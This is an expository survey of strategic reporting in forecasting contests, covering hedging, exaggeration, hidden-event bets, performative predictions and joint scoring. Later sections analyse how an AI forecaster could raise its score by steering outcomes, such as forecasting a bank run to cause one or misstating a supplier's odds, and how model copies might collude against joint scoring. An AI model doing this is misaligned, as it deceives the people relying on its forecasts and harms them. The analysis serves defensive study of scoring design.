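The paradox depends on some entrants being almost perfect. When Aldous raised the range of errors from 0–30 points to 15–45, more accurate entrants were again more likely to win, though by less than one might expect. He also notes that his model assumes that entrants' errors are independent. Real entrants often rely on the same evidence and err in the same direction, which leaves fewer independent chances for someone to get lucky.

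### A strong forecaster who gains by hedging

Adding questions to a forecasting competition does not always make contestants roughly truthful, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. They call the common belief that it does "folklore", and cite Aldous's remark that honesty is best "in the long run". Aldous was writing about expected scores, however, and says elsewhere in his article that the best strategy for winning is not truthful. The post *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* argues that prizes for the top few distort forecasts more when there are fewer questions.

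In a counterexample from Monroe and colleagues, the entrant with the best total Brier score wins. Every event has a true probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal chance. One forecaster knows which, while her rivals know nothing and believe 50% every time. She does better by moving halfway towards her rivals' belief, reporting 30% instead of 10% and 70% instead of 90%.

To see why, call it an upset when the less likely outcome happens, and let s be the share of questions that end in upsets. If the rivals all report 50%, the average Brier scores are:

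- rivals: 0.25
- informed forecaster, truthful: 0.01(1 − s) + 0.81s = 0.01 + 0.8s
- informed forecaster, hedged: 0.09(1 − s) + 0.49s = 0.09 + 0.4s

The truthful reports win if fewer than 30% of the questions are upsets, and the hedged reports win if fewer than 40% are. Hedging therefore wins whenever truthful reporting would, and also when between 30% and 40% of the questions are upsets. Hedging gives her a worse expected score, but a bad run of upsets hurts her score less.

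If she were certain that every rival would report exactly 50%, she could do even better by reporting 49% and 51%. Reporting halfway values is safer when rivals might stray a little from 50%, and the proof by Monroe and colleagues allows for this. In the example, the proof has two cases. If up to 30% of the questions are upsets, the hedged reports beat every rival. If there are more upsets, the hedged reports score better than the truthful ones would have, so they beat any rival that the truthful ones would have beaten. The contest therefore has no equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own) where everyone is nearly truthful, however many questions there are.

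The theorem does not give the size of the gain, which can be tiny. Suppose a truthful forecaster gives 10% or 90% on each of 100 questions, and her rivals give 50% on all of them. She fails to beat them only if there are at least 30 upsets when she expects 10, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. The conditions in Monroe and colleagues' proof also require about 2,300 questions in this example, and with that many the gain is far smaller still.

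Hedging matters more when the informed forecaster's advantage is modest. Suppose there are 100 questions, each with a true probability of 40% or 60%. She beats rivals who report 50% about 82% of the time if she reports truthfully, and about 94% of the time if she reports 45% and 55% instead. The proof does not cover this case, but the calculation is the same.

Rivals who want to win won't necessarily stay at 50%. Monroe and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for very short contests with two entrants. With one question, the informed forecaster gives the more likely outcome 100%, and her rival picks 0% or 100% at random. If the true probability is 10% or 90%, the informed forecaster wins 70% of the time.

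In a contest with two questions, each with a probability of 40% or 60%, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of answering 50% to both. Otherwise, she answers 50% to one and assigns 100% to the likelier outcome of the other. She hedges or exaggerates on every question and never reports what she believes. Monroe and colleagues leave the equilibrium of longer contests as an open problem.

### When two rivals stay nearly truthful

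Monroe and colleagues also prove, however, that two entrants of similar strength each do best by reporting something close to the truth if neither can predict the other's reports well and both have a realistic chance of winning.

One question can change the difference between two entrants' totals by at most one point. If the rest of the contest could easily go either way by several points, each small improvement in the score on that question adds about the same amount to an entrant's chance of winning. Maximising the chance of winning is then almost the same as maximising the expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting truthfully.

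Suppose each point of Brier score adds about β to a forecaster's chance of winning, and this linear approximation is never off by more than ε. Reporting a probability that differs from the forecaster's belief by d lowers the expected score by d², which lowers the approximate chance of winning by βd². The approximation error can offset at most 2ε of that loss, so a misreport can't improve the chance of winning if βd² is greater than 2ε. The report that maximizes the chance of winning is therefore within √(2ε/β) of the forecaster's belief.

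The proof needs three conditions to keep this number small:

- The difference in total scores has a standard deviation of at least 4 points, whatever the entrant reports.
- Each entrant's chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%.
- Each is unsure enough about the other's reports that the difference in scores varies smoothly, without large jumps.

Under these conditions, the limit on misreporting shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many questions.

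Monroe and colleagues consider their conditions reasonable for real contests, but the first is demanding. MacKay (2025) shows in *Who has the best probabilities?* that if two forecasters' reports typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the difference in their totals over N questions is at most δ√N. For this standard deviation to reach 4 would take at least about 1,600 questions if their reports typically differ by 10 percentage points, or 400 if they differ by 20.

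The forecasters must also be about equally accurate. If one is perfect and the other is always off by 10 percentage points, the perfect forecaster's expected lead after 1,600 questions is 16 points, or four standard deviations, and the other has almost no chance of winning. The proof covers rivals who often disagree but are about equally accurate. Close rivals in shorter contests may also do best by reporting almost truthfully, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

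### How being ahead or behind changes the best report

An entrant's chance of beating a rival depends on her expected lead and on how much the difference in their scores could vary. The table gives made-up examples in Brier points, assuming the difference follows a bell curve.

| Entrant and strategy | Expected lead | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, truthful | 1 | 2 | 69% |
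| Ahead, hedging | 0.9 | 1 | 82% |
| Behind, truthful | −1 | 1 | 16% |
| Behind, exaggerating | −1.5 | 3 | 31% |

Both misreports worsen the entrant's expected score but improve her chance of winning. An entrant who is behind gains from more variation in her score, because an ordinary result isn't enough to win, while a leader gains from less.

A leader can best reduce the variation in her lead by moving her reports towards her rival's, which may mean moving away from 50%. If she believes 80% and her closest rival says 95%, a report of 90% protects her lead better than one of 70%. If she copied him exactly, they would score the same on that question and her lead wouldn't change.

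MacKay did almost exactly this when he was leading a football forecasting contest in the University of York's mathematics department, with a few matches of the 2010 World Cup left. He gave more cautious probabilities than he had calculated and realised that they nearly matched the bookmakers'. His head of department, who was second, had been using probabilities from bookmakers' odds all along. MacKay won by 0.002 in average Brier score and thinks he was probably lucky. After the department switched to the log score, some players gambled everything near the end and finished with a score of minus infinity.

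Leaders and those behind them often behave this way in other competitions too. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards (2024)* cites studies in which less able chicken producers chose riskier strategies and mutual fund managers took more risk after a poor first half of the year. It also cites a 2003 study by Taylor that found the opposite, with leading fund managers taking more risk and those behind taking less. The rule is therefore a prediction about entrants who want to win, and people don't always follow it.

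Exaggerating does not always help an entrant who is behind. Her expected loss in score grows in proportion to the number of questions on which she exaggerates, while the spread in her score due to luck grows only with the square root of that number. In numerical experiments with many questions, Monroe and colleagues found no exaggerating strategy that worked for the uninformed rivals. They conjecture that none works once there are enough questions.

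### One strong entrant or many equal ones

If one entrant is much stronger than the rest and knows it, the theory predicts that she will hedge towards her rivals, so her reports will understate what she knows and she may look underconfident. Weaker entrants will exaggerate, at least in contests short enough for them to win by luck. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, with enough questions, one of the best forecasters will still win with high probability even if the reports are far from truthful. Untruthful reports would remain a problem for an organiser who wants to use the probabilities themselves.

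When entrants are about equally skilled, their incentive to report truthfully depends on how many of them there are. Two equally skilled forecasters may stay nearly truthful, but a forecaster with nine equally skilled rivals has to beat the best of them. If the ten scores vary independently, the best of the nine rivals' scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than her expected score. She therefore has the incentives of someone who is behind, even though she is as good as anyone in the field. For this reason, Monroe and colleagues expect good forecasters to exaggerate when there are more than two of them.

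Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, likewise found that winner-take-all contests make forecasts differ too much from one another. Wanting a good reputation can have the opposite effect. Forecasters who want to seem well informed, and whose audience expects them to be honest, shade their reports towards what everyone believed at the start.

The most extreme case is a very large field in which everyone has the same information. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* that entrants then report only 0% or 100%. On a single question, the share reporting 100% roughly matches the event's true probability, and the winner is just someone who guessed right. A model's answers split in the same way when training rewards only the best answer in each group.

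With more than a few questions, this result applies only to contests with an enormous number of entrants. Such an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist only with at least 2,048 entrants for ten questions and more than two quadrillion for fifty. Frongillo and colleagues suspect that entrants in smaller contests may do better with less extreme reports, but it is still unknown how far they should exaggerate in a contest of ordinary size.

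## Who responds to the incentive when an entrant is a model

A person who exaggerates a forecast to win a contest both wants the prize and chooses the number, but when a bot enters, these roles can be split. The operator collects the prize and can change the bot's output before submitting it. The model's developers chose which forecasts to reward in training and which version to release. The model may also answer differently if its prompt mentions a contest. Entrants have clearly adjusted their output to win in some cases, but there is almost no evidence about how models respond to being told they are competing.

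### Operators who adjust the output

An operator can exaggerate a bot's forecasts with one line of code that pushes each one away from 50%. The same line could be a sincere correction if the bot's past forecasts were too cautious, so the code alone doesn't show the operator's motive.

Operators also have an honest reason to cap extreme forecasts, since organisers sometimes resolve questions wrongly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) derives the best cap under the log score when true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and a share η of questions resolve the wrong way. The operator should then keep every report at least 2η/(1 + 2η) away from both 0% and 100%. If 1% of questions resolve wrongly, all reports should stay between about 2% and 98%.

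A Metaculus survey of bot makers shows what they did in spring 2026, but not why. Bots that extremised their forecasts in code tended to have lower peer scores (a correlation of −0.30 across 41 bots), while capping had almost no correlation with scores (−0.03). None of the 33 features tested had a statistically significant link with performance after correction for the number of tests. The negative correlation for extremising could reflect exaggeration to win or sincere corrections that went too far.

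The best-documented case of an entrant optimising for the prize involves a statistical model and predates language models. Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, runs a yearly contest on the US college basketball tournament. Entrants give a probability for every possible pairing of teams, and Kaggle averages the log score over the 63 games played. Each entrant could submit two sets of predictions, according to adamwlev's *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*.

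Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, won in 2017 against more than 440 competitors. The blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017) quotes an interview in which he described his method. He built one model of the games and another, trained on entries from 2015, to predict what his rivals would submit. He then simulated the tournament and the leaderboard 10,000 times. His game model gave a range of plausible probabilities for each game, and he drew many pairs of entries from that range. He submitted the pair that most often reached the top five, the prize-winning places.

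Landgraf estimated that submitting his best estimates would have given him a 15% chance of a prize, and that the optimised pair raised this to 25%. Part of the gain presumably came from having two entries. His win is weak evidence that the method works, since by his own estimate he would miss the prizes three times out of four. Before the next year's contest, he told Battelle, in *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, that he had about a 4% chance of finishing in the top three. Lopez similarly writes, in *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament*, that his team's winning entry in 2014 would probably have finished outside the top ten even if its model had contained the true probability of every game.

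Other entrants gambled more crudely. Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th of 341, reported that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had adjusted their predictions for a few games by hand. Giving 50% on an evenly matched game adds a penalty of 0.693 points, or 0.011 when averaged over 63 games. An entrant who gives the winner nearly 100% avoids almost all of that penalty, which is a larger gain than the 0.009 that separated Arfa's team from the median. Someone with two entries can give a different team nearly 100% in each, which ruins one entry but is certain to improve the other.

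### One hidden coin and two opposite bots

Paleka and colleagues show that an entrant can gain much more by betting on a hidden event that affects many questions than by betting on a single game, which helps with only one.

In their example, someone secretly flips a fair coin before the contest. Every flip in the contest then has a two-thirds chance of heads if the hidden coin landed heads, and a one-third chance if it landed tails. Entrants must forecast all the contest flips, and the honest forecast for each is a 50% chance of heads. A bot that bets on the hidden coin instead reports the same number for every flip, either 67% or 33%. The table shows the expected log scores per flip.

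| Forecast for every flip | If the hidden coin is heads | If it is tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 67% | −0.637 | −0.868 | −0.752 |
| 33% | −0.868 | −0.637 | −0.752 |

Either bet scores worse on average than the honest forecast. But the bot that reports 67% beats it whenever more than 58.5% of the flips are heads. With 100 flips, this happens about 96% of the time if the hidden coin is heads and almost never if it is tails, so the bot wins about 48% of the time.

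An operator who enters one bot on each side wins about 96% of the time, or about 82% if there are only 20 flips. Adding honest rivals doesn't lower the operator's chances, because the rivals all report 50% and so get the same score. If the contest paid or charged entrants by the point, the operator would expect to lose about 0.059 points per flip on each bot. If it only awards prizes, the losing bot costs only what it takes to run. This is one reason for contests to limit entries per operator.

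An election can play the role of the hidden coin. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 who must answer questions about US policy in 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under a Republican and a Democratic president and averages the two, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. An entrant who wants to finish first can instead answer every question as if one candidate had already won. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had tried to maximise his chance of winning and had favoured answers that few competitors would give.

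The bet helps less when forecasters can learn about the hidden event as the contest goes on. If seven of the first ten flips are heads, the odds are 16 to 1 that the hidden coin was heads, and the honest forecast for the next flip rises to about 65%, nearly matching the forecast of the bot that guessed correctly from the start. An operator can therefore gain less from such a bet in contests where questions open and close one after another than in contests where everyone must answer every question on the first day.

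### Training and selection

Contests and benchmarks can favour such bets even if nobody makes them deliberately. Suppose a developer has three versions of a model, which answer the coin questions with 33%, 50% and 67%, and releases the one with the best score on 100 past flips. She will release one of the two overconfident versions about 96% of the time. The next set of questions will depend on a new hidden coin, and on those questions either overconfident version will have a worse expected score than the 50% version.

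Training on a proper score, as Turtel and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this. A developer who trains many versions this way and keeps the winner of a single test still selects partly for lucky bets. Customers do the same if they buy whichever system tops a leaderboard.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods. The model must also forecast from a different date in each test. If it always forecasts as of September 2024, the same undecided election affects every test, however late the questions resolve.

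They considered it unclear in 2025 whether language models were making such bets, because the models' answers were too inconsistent to carry one assumption through many questions. The best models of late 2026 are more consistent, at least on the artificial problems described earlier, so inconsistency is now a weaker reason to expect that models don't make such bets.

### A model told that it is competing

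If a model's training data covers forecasting contests, it probably includes the advice to take risks when behind. The model might follow that advice if it is told that only first place counts. No published experiment seems to have tested this by giving a model the same questions with and without such a prompt and comparing the probabilities, though several studies come close.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition such as heart disease or diabetes. They compared an ordinary prompt with one in which they told the model that its answer would be judged by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the probabilities changed about as much between the two prompts as they did when the ordinary prompt was run again. Those from Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, changed considerably more. Squared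 error is a proper score, so a truthful forecaster has no reason to change her answer when she learns about it. The stronger models behaved as one would hope, but the experiment gave them no incentive to misreport.

In Todasco's *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), three models predicted whether six other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. In one condition, the prompt told them to be accurate. In the other, they started with a million units of an imaginary currency, bet on each prediction at even odds and had to end with as much as possible. They were right 81.5% of the time when betting and 79.1% when not, a difference that could easily be due to chance with nine runs per condition.

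The sizes of the bets were more informative. The models were right on 168 of the 170 bets of 40,000 or more, but on only 74% of bets of up to 1,000. They spread their money over many bets smaller than the maximum of 100,000, and in one round Qwen 3 Max staked a single unit on every prediction. This wasn't the simplest way to pursue the stated goal. At even odds, a player who cares only about her expected final balance would bet the maximum on each of her surest predictions until the money ran out. Because the models had no rivals to beat and gave yes-or-no predictions, the study can't show whether a contest makes models exaggerate.

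Two other papers measured only accuracy, so they don't show how a prize changes the probabilities a model reports. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many ways of wording a forecasting prompt. In its second study, only one wording had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it made the forecasts less accurate. *Can Competition Enhance the Proficiency of Agents Powered by Large Language Models* (2025) had agents compete at forecasting time series, rewarding good results and eliminating the weakest agents.

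An inexpensive direct test could give a model the same questions and articles many times, with prompts that differ only in what they reward: points, first place in a field of 300, or first place when the model is already ahead. If the model responds to these incentives, its forecasts should become more extreme when it is competing for first place in the large field and move towards its rivals' forecasts when it is ahead. The test would need several wordings of each prompt to separate a response to the prize from ordinary sensitivity to phrasing.

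### Competing against a truthful model

If a model reports its best estimate whatever the prize, and its operator submits that number unchanged, any rival who can predict the report gains an advantage.

Suppose a model truthfully reports 80% on a single question, and its rival, Maya, also thinks the probability is 80%. If she reports 80%, they tie and a coin toss gives her a 50% chance of winning. If she reports 81%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance of happening, and her expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001. She has no reason to go higher, because 95% would win in the same cases. Two people who both want to win can push each other up to 100%, but the truthful model keeps reporting 80% whatever Maya does.

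Maya's report reveals little about what she believes, even though it may look reasonable. She does best by reporting just above the model's forecast if she believes the probability is above 50%, and just below it if she believes the probability is below 50%. Suppose she believes it is 60%, and so thinks the model's forecast of 80% is much too high. She still reports 81%. An organiser who averages the two reports gets 80.5%, whereas averaging her actual belief with the model's forecast would give 70%.

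If the model is her only rival, she can use the same trick in a contest of any length, even with no forecasting skill. She copies the model on every question except the one where it is most confident. If it gives 98% there, she reports 99%. Their scores then differ only on that question, so she wins 98% of the time if the model is well calibrated.

This requires her to know the model's reports almost exactly. Suppose there are 100 questions on which the model says 80%, and her guesses of its reports are typically off by 2 points. Those errors give the difference in their total Brier scores a standard deviation of about 0.16. She can gain at most 0.04 on the question where she deliberately reports a higher probability than the model, so luck on the other questions will usually decide the result. Running the same model herself might not be enough, because its answers vary from one run to the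 next. The truthful model's operator could also protect it by adding or subtracting 2 points at random on every question, which would worsen its expected Brier score by only 0.0004 per question.

The model's position gets worse with more rivals. If one entrant reports 81% and another 79%, a model that reports 80% can't win the question, whatever the outcome. An operator with two bots could have one report above the model and the other below it, and one of them would be certain to beat it. But against several people who all want to win, reporting just above the model isn't enough, since someone else may go higher. In the Metaculus Cup, where bots can't win money, a person gains nothing by beating a bot unless she also beats the other people.

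The entrants who gain are those who can best predict the model, and they may know nothing else. The organiser can then no longer tell from the prize who the best forecaster is, or from the reports how much people disagree with the model. Entrants also put effort into predicting one another that they could have put into predicting the events, a problem Witkowski and colleagues point out in Landgraf's case. The organiser still has the model's own truthful forecast, but the model's operator has a reason to start adjusting its reports because it keeps losing to entrants who know no more than the model does.

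### Forecasts that change what happens

The discussion so far has assumed that forecasters can't affect the events they forecast. The theory of proper scoring needs this assumption. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. The assumption can fail when people act on a forecast, and it is more likely to fail if many of them consult the same model.

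The problem arises because, under any strictly proper score, a truthful forecaster expects to score better on predictable events than on uncertain ones. Her expected Brier score is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 10% or 90% chance. Normally she can't change how predictable an event is, but if her forecast influences the event, she can improve her score by making it more predictable.

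Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers see the forecast and decide what to do. If the newspaper publishes p, the chance of a bank run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is accurate if it equals the chance that results from publishing it. In this example, 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. The table adds two other forecasts and the Brier score each would earn on average.

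| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a bank run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Under one proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, a forecast that is inaccurate and helps cause the run. Under the log score, which is also proper, the highest-scoring forecast is about 97%, which leads to a run about 94% of the time. Both rules therefore reward the forecaster for frightening the bank's customers.

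Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never an accurate one. In simulations where the forecast influenced the outcome in simple ways, they often found errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points. For yes-no questions, a scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as one likes, but it has to penalize errors at some probabilities vastly more than at others, so a model trained on it might learn little about the rest of the range. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can ensure such accuracy in general.

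The developer could instead change the training so that it ignores the forecast's influence. They would publish a forecast, observe how often the event happens, train the model towards that frequency and repeat. In the bank example, a model that starts at 50% would drift down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% would drift up to 90%. Both end points are accurate, and which one the model reaches depends on where it starts, so the developer would still have to choose a starting point that leads to the harmless one.

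Training on events that have already resolved, as Turtel and colleagues did, doesn't reward steering either, since the outcome is fixed before the model answers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways steering could still arise. A model might compare the expected scores of different forecasts, taking into account how each forecast would affect the world. Companies might also keep using whichever system scores best, without noticing that some of its success comes from influencing events. For most contest questions, such as how many cars Tesla delivers in a quarter, a single entrant's forecast probably has almost no effect on the outcome.

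### Scoring two models against each other

Some events have no accurate forecast, because publishing any forecast changes the outcome. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that introduces social distancing whenever the forecast says that Covid cases will probably rise. If distancing always works, a forecast of many cases prompts the government to prevent them, while a forecast of few lets cases rise because the government doesn't act. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Both can be right, because publishing them affects cases only through the government's choice of policy.

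But the forecaster can still influence that choice. Hudson retells an example from Othman and Sandholm, which can be applied to a company choosing between two suppliers. Supplier A has a 50% chance of delivering on time, and supplier B has a 25% chance. The company asks a model for both probabilities, picks the supplier with the higher forecast and scores the model on that forecast. If the model reports both probabilities truthfully, the company picks A and the model's expected log score is −0.693. If the model instead reports 20% for A and the true 25% for B, the company picks B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to −0.562. The company ends up with the worse supplier and never tests the false forecast for A.

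Hudson's solution, joint scoring, is to ask two or more models for forecasts and subtract the average score of the others from each model's own score, as the peer score does. This works with any strictly proper score applied to the forecasts for the action taken. Suppose the company asks two models and uses the more favourable forecast for each supplier. Both models report 25% for B, and the table shows what happens when they report different numbers for A.

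| Reports for supplier A | Company picks | Model 1's log score | Model 1's joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50% | A | −0.693 | 0 |
| Model 1 says 20%, model 2 says 50% | A | −0.916 | −0.223 |
| Both say 20% | B | −0.562 | 0 |

Steering the company to B no longer helps model 1, because the easier question improves both models' scores equally and the subtraction cancels the improvement. The last row isn't stable either, because model 2 could switch to 50% and bring the company back to A. Model 2 would then gain 0.223, and model 1 would lose the same amount. Overstating B's chance fails for a similar reason. If model 1 reports 60% for B, the company picks B, and a truthful model 2 gains about 0.25.

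Hudson proves that in every equilibrium under these rules, the decision maker picks the action she would choose if she knew the true probabilities, and all the models report the true probabilities of that action's outcomes. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and models alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The models have less reason to be accurate about actions the decision maker doesn't take, unless she sometimes chooses at random among acceptable ones.

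He tested the idea on small simulated decisions with eight possible actions. Models trained on their own scores steered the decision maker towards predictable actions and became less accurate about the rest. Models trained on joint scores kept improving, and so did the decision maker's results. Joint scoring also removed steering from models that had already learned it.

Ordinary contest questions are still open to steering under the peer score, because they ask for one forecast rather than a separate forecast under each possible decision. In the bank example, two models might compete on the difference in their Brier scores while the newspaper publishes the higher forecast. If one forecasts 10%, the other can forecast 100%, make a run 94.6% likely and win easily. Hudson's result requires that forecasts affect the outcome only through the decision maker's choice.

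The proof also assumes that all the models know the true probabilities. Hudson found similar results in simulations where the models disagreed, but he leaves the theory for models with different information to future work. The decision maker must also stick to a suitable rule for using the forecasts, even when the models contradict each other.

Finally, each model must treat the others' reports as fixed, which rules out collusion. Joint scores always add up to zero, so colluding models can't all improve their scores. But if both report 20% for supplier A, each still scores zero, and the company still picks B. Two models that preferred B for some other reason could therefore get it chosen without lowering their scores, as long as neither broke the agreement. An operator who owned both models and collected their combined score would get zero whatever the models reported, so would have no incentive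 to make them truthful.

Copies of a model might coordinate without any agreement. If two copies reason in the same way, neither can expect to tell the truth while the other lies, so neither expects to gain by exposing the other's lie. Hudson successfully trained models against copies of themselves, but his training method held the copy's forecast fixed at each step. A model that works out what its copy will do doesn't have to treat that forecast as fixed.

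## What happens when everyone can see a model's forecast

Publishing a model's forecast can make a crowd's average less accurate, even if nobody in the crowd is trying to win a prize. Suppose a website publishes a model's forecast of how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter, and nine people then make their own forecasts, each sensibly taking the model's number into account. Any error in that number carries over into all nine forecasts, so averaging them doesn't remove it.

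### One public signal and nine private ones

Everyone can see the model's forecast, so it is a public signal. Each person also has a private signal, such as her own estimate from shipping records. Suppose the ten signals are right on average and equally precise, and their errors are unrelated. A forecast's error variance is its average squared error, scaled here so that each signal's is 1.

A person who wants her own forecast to be as accurate as possible averages the model's number and her private signal, which gives her an error variance of 0.5. The average of all nine forecasts then puts a weight of one half on the model's number and one eighteenth on each private signal. Its error variance is

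(1/2)² + 9 × (1/18)² = 0.278.

Someone who saw all ten signals would give each a weight of one tenth and get an error variance of 0.1. If the website had published nothing, the nine people would have reported their private signals, and their average would have had an error variance of 1/9, or 0.111. The published forecast therefore makes each person more accurate but makes their average less accurate.

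Adding people hardly improves the average. With a thousand of them, the average still gives the model half the weight, so its error variance stays above 0.25, while the lowest achievable variance falls to about 0.001. Weighting forecasters unequally doesn't solve the problem either. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that any weight on a forecaster applies to both her private information and the information she shares with everyone else.

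The nine forecasts also agree with one another more than their accuracy justifies. They differ only because of the private signals, which have half the weight, so the standard deviation across the forecasts is about 0.5. An observer who assumed the forecasts were independent would expect their average to be off by about 0.17, but the typical error is about 0.53.

With a more accurate model, the average forecast gives even less weight to private information. If the model is as precise as all nine private signals together, it should get half the weight in the average, but each person will give it nine tenths. The average then has an error variance of 0.091, compared with 0.056 if the model got half the weight.

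### How competition can improve the average

All nine people in this example report truthfully. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) shows that a contest that rewards them for misreporting can produce a better average. In this contest, each entrant gives a single number for an uncertain quantity, and whoever is closest wins the prize.

A truthful forecast has the best chance of being close to the outcome. But the public signal pulls everyone's forecast in the same direction, so a truthful entrant is likely to have many rivals nearby. If she moves towards her private signal, she will be close to the outcome less often, but when she is, fewer rivals will be near her. Lichtendahl and colleagues prove that in a large crowd, entrants give their private signals more weight than they would in a truthful forecast.

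The table shows what this does to the example with nine people.

| Weight on private signal | Error variance of one forecast | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (truthful) | 0.50 | 0.278 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.144 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.100 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.111 |

When the private signal has a weight of 0.7, each forecast is slightly worse than the truthful one, but the error variance of the average falls by almost half. This happens because the errors in the private signals largely cancel out in the average, and the error in the public signal now has a weight of only 0.3.

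The 2011 slides by Lichtendahl and colleagues give a formula for how far entrants will go. When the public and private signals are equally precise, it reduces to

w = (√(5 + 4n) − 1) / 2,

where w is the weight on the private signal and n says how informative a signal is. A signal with n = 1 is worth one direct observation of the quantity, such as one past quarter's deliveries if every quarter were a random draw from the same distribution. The weight is 0.62 when signals are almost worthless, about 0.7 when each is worth a fifth of an observation, and 1 when each is worth a whole one.

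When signals are worth more than one observation, the private signals are so similar that relying on them no longer distinguishes an entrant from the others. In equilibrium, she ignores the public signal and adds random noise to her private one. Her forecast then looks the same as if she had reported only the last observation she saw, which is roughly what people do when they judge by whatever comes to mind most easily.

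In a large crowd this noise averages out and the competitive average is still more accurate than the truthful one, but in a small crowd it may not be. If nine people behaved this way and each signal were worth three observations, their average would have an error variance of 0.33 in the table's units, compared with 0.278 for truthful reports.

### When competition does not help

The theorem is about very large crowds, and ordinary contests may be too small to show the effect. *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (Peker, 2022) tested contests of ten people. Students recruited online predicted how many heads would come up in 100 flips of a biased coin. Each student first saw ten sample flips that were shown to everyone and ten that were shown only to them, so the shared and private signals were equally precise, as in the example above.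 In the contest, the closest forecast won £18.

Contestants departed from the best estimate more often than people whom Peker paid for their own accuracy, but they moved towards the shared flips almost as often as towards their private ones. On average, they leaned towards their private flips 0.2 points less than the comparison group did (standard error 0.7), so there was no sign of the predicted lean towards private flips. Peker's explanation is that in a group of ten, a tie is unlikely and an entrant has little reason to stand out.

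Paying for the accuracy of the group's average worked better. Peker put one person with private flips in each group, alongside nine who had only the shared ones. The people with private flips leaned towards those flips by 3.4 points more than the comparison group did, though few did so consistently.

The effect of competition also depends on the form of the question. In a contest on a single yes-no question, competition can lead forecasters to submit reports that hide their private information from anyone who averages them. Maya, for example, believed the probability was 60% but reported 81% to beat a model at 80%.

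Witkowski and colleagues reply more generally to the case for competition. They accept that an average of strategic reports can beat an average of truthful ones, but point out that an organiser can use more advanced methods, which consistently do better than a simple average in practice and can take advantage of truthful reports.

The reply is especially strong when the public signal is a published model forecast, because the organiser can see it as well. Suppose the model forecasts 500,000 deliveries and nine truthful people average 480,000. If each gave the model half the weight, their private signals must average 460,000. The best combination is one tenth of the model's number plus nine tenths of that average, or 464,000. In general it equals

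1.8 × the people's average − 0.8 × the model's forecast,

and its error variance is 0.1, the best achievable. Strategic reports with a private weight of 0.7 reached only 0.144.

Sometimes the organiser can't see what information the forecasters have in common. For this case, Palley and Soll (2019) ask each person for a forecast and a guess at the average forecast of the others (*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*). The guesses rely more on public information than the forecasts do. In the example, a truthful forecast is half public signal and half private, while a truthful guess is three quarters public and one quarter private. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes multiplying the average forecast by three and subtracting twice the average guess. In the example, this cancels the public signal and leaves the average of the private signals, with an error variance of 0.111.

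### People who copy or anchor on models

These corrections depend on how much weight people give a model's forecast, which may not be the weight it deserves. Yaniv et al. (2012) argue that people who already have an opinion give others' opinions less weight than their own. This makes individuals less accurate than they could be, but it can make the crowd's average more accurate. If the nine people gave the model a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, their average would have an error variance of 0.144 without any contest.

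An organiser who didn't know this could increase the error by correcting for the model's influence. The formula above assumes that people gave the model a weight of one half. If they gave it only 0.3, the formula subtracts more of the model's forecast than they had put in, which raises the error variance from 0.144 to 0.244.

Copying has the opposite effect. If three of the nine people submit the model's number unchanged and the other six report truthfully, the model's weight in the average rises to two thirds and the error variance increases to 0.463. Each copier also submits a less accurate forecast than she could have made, but she avoids the work of making it.

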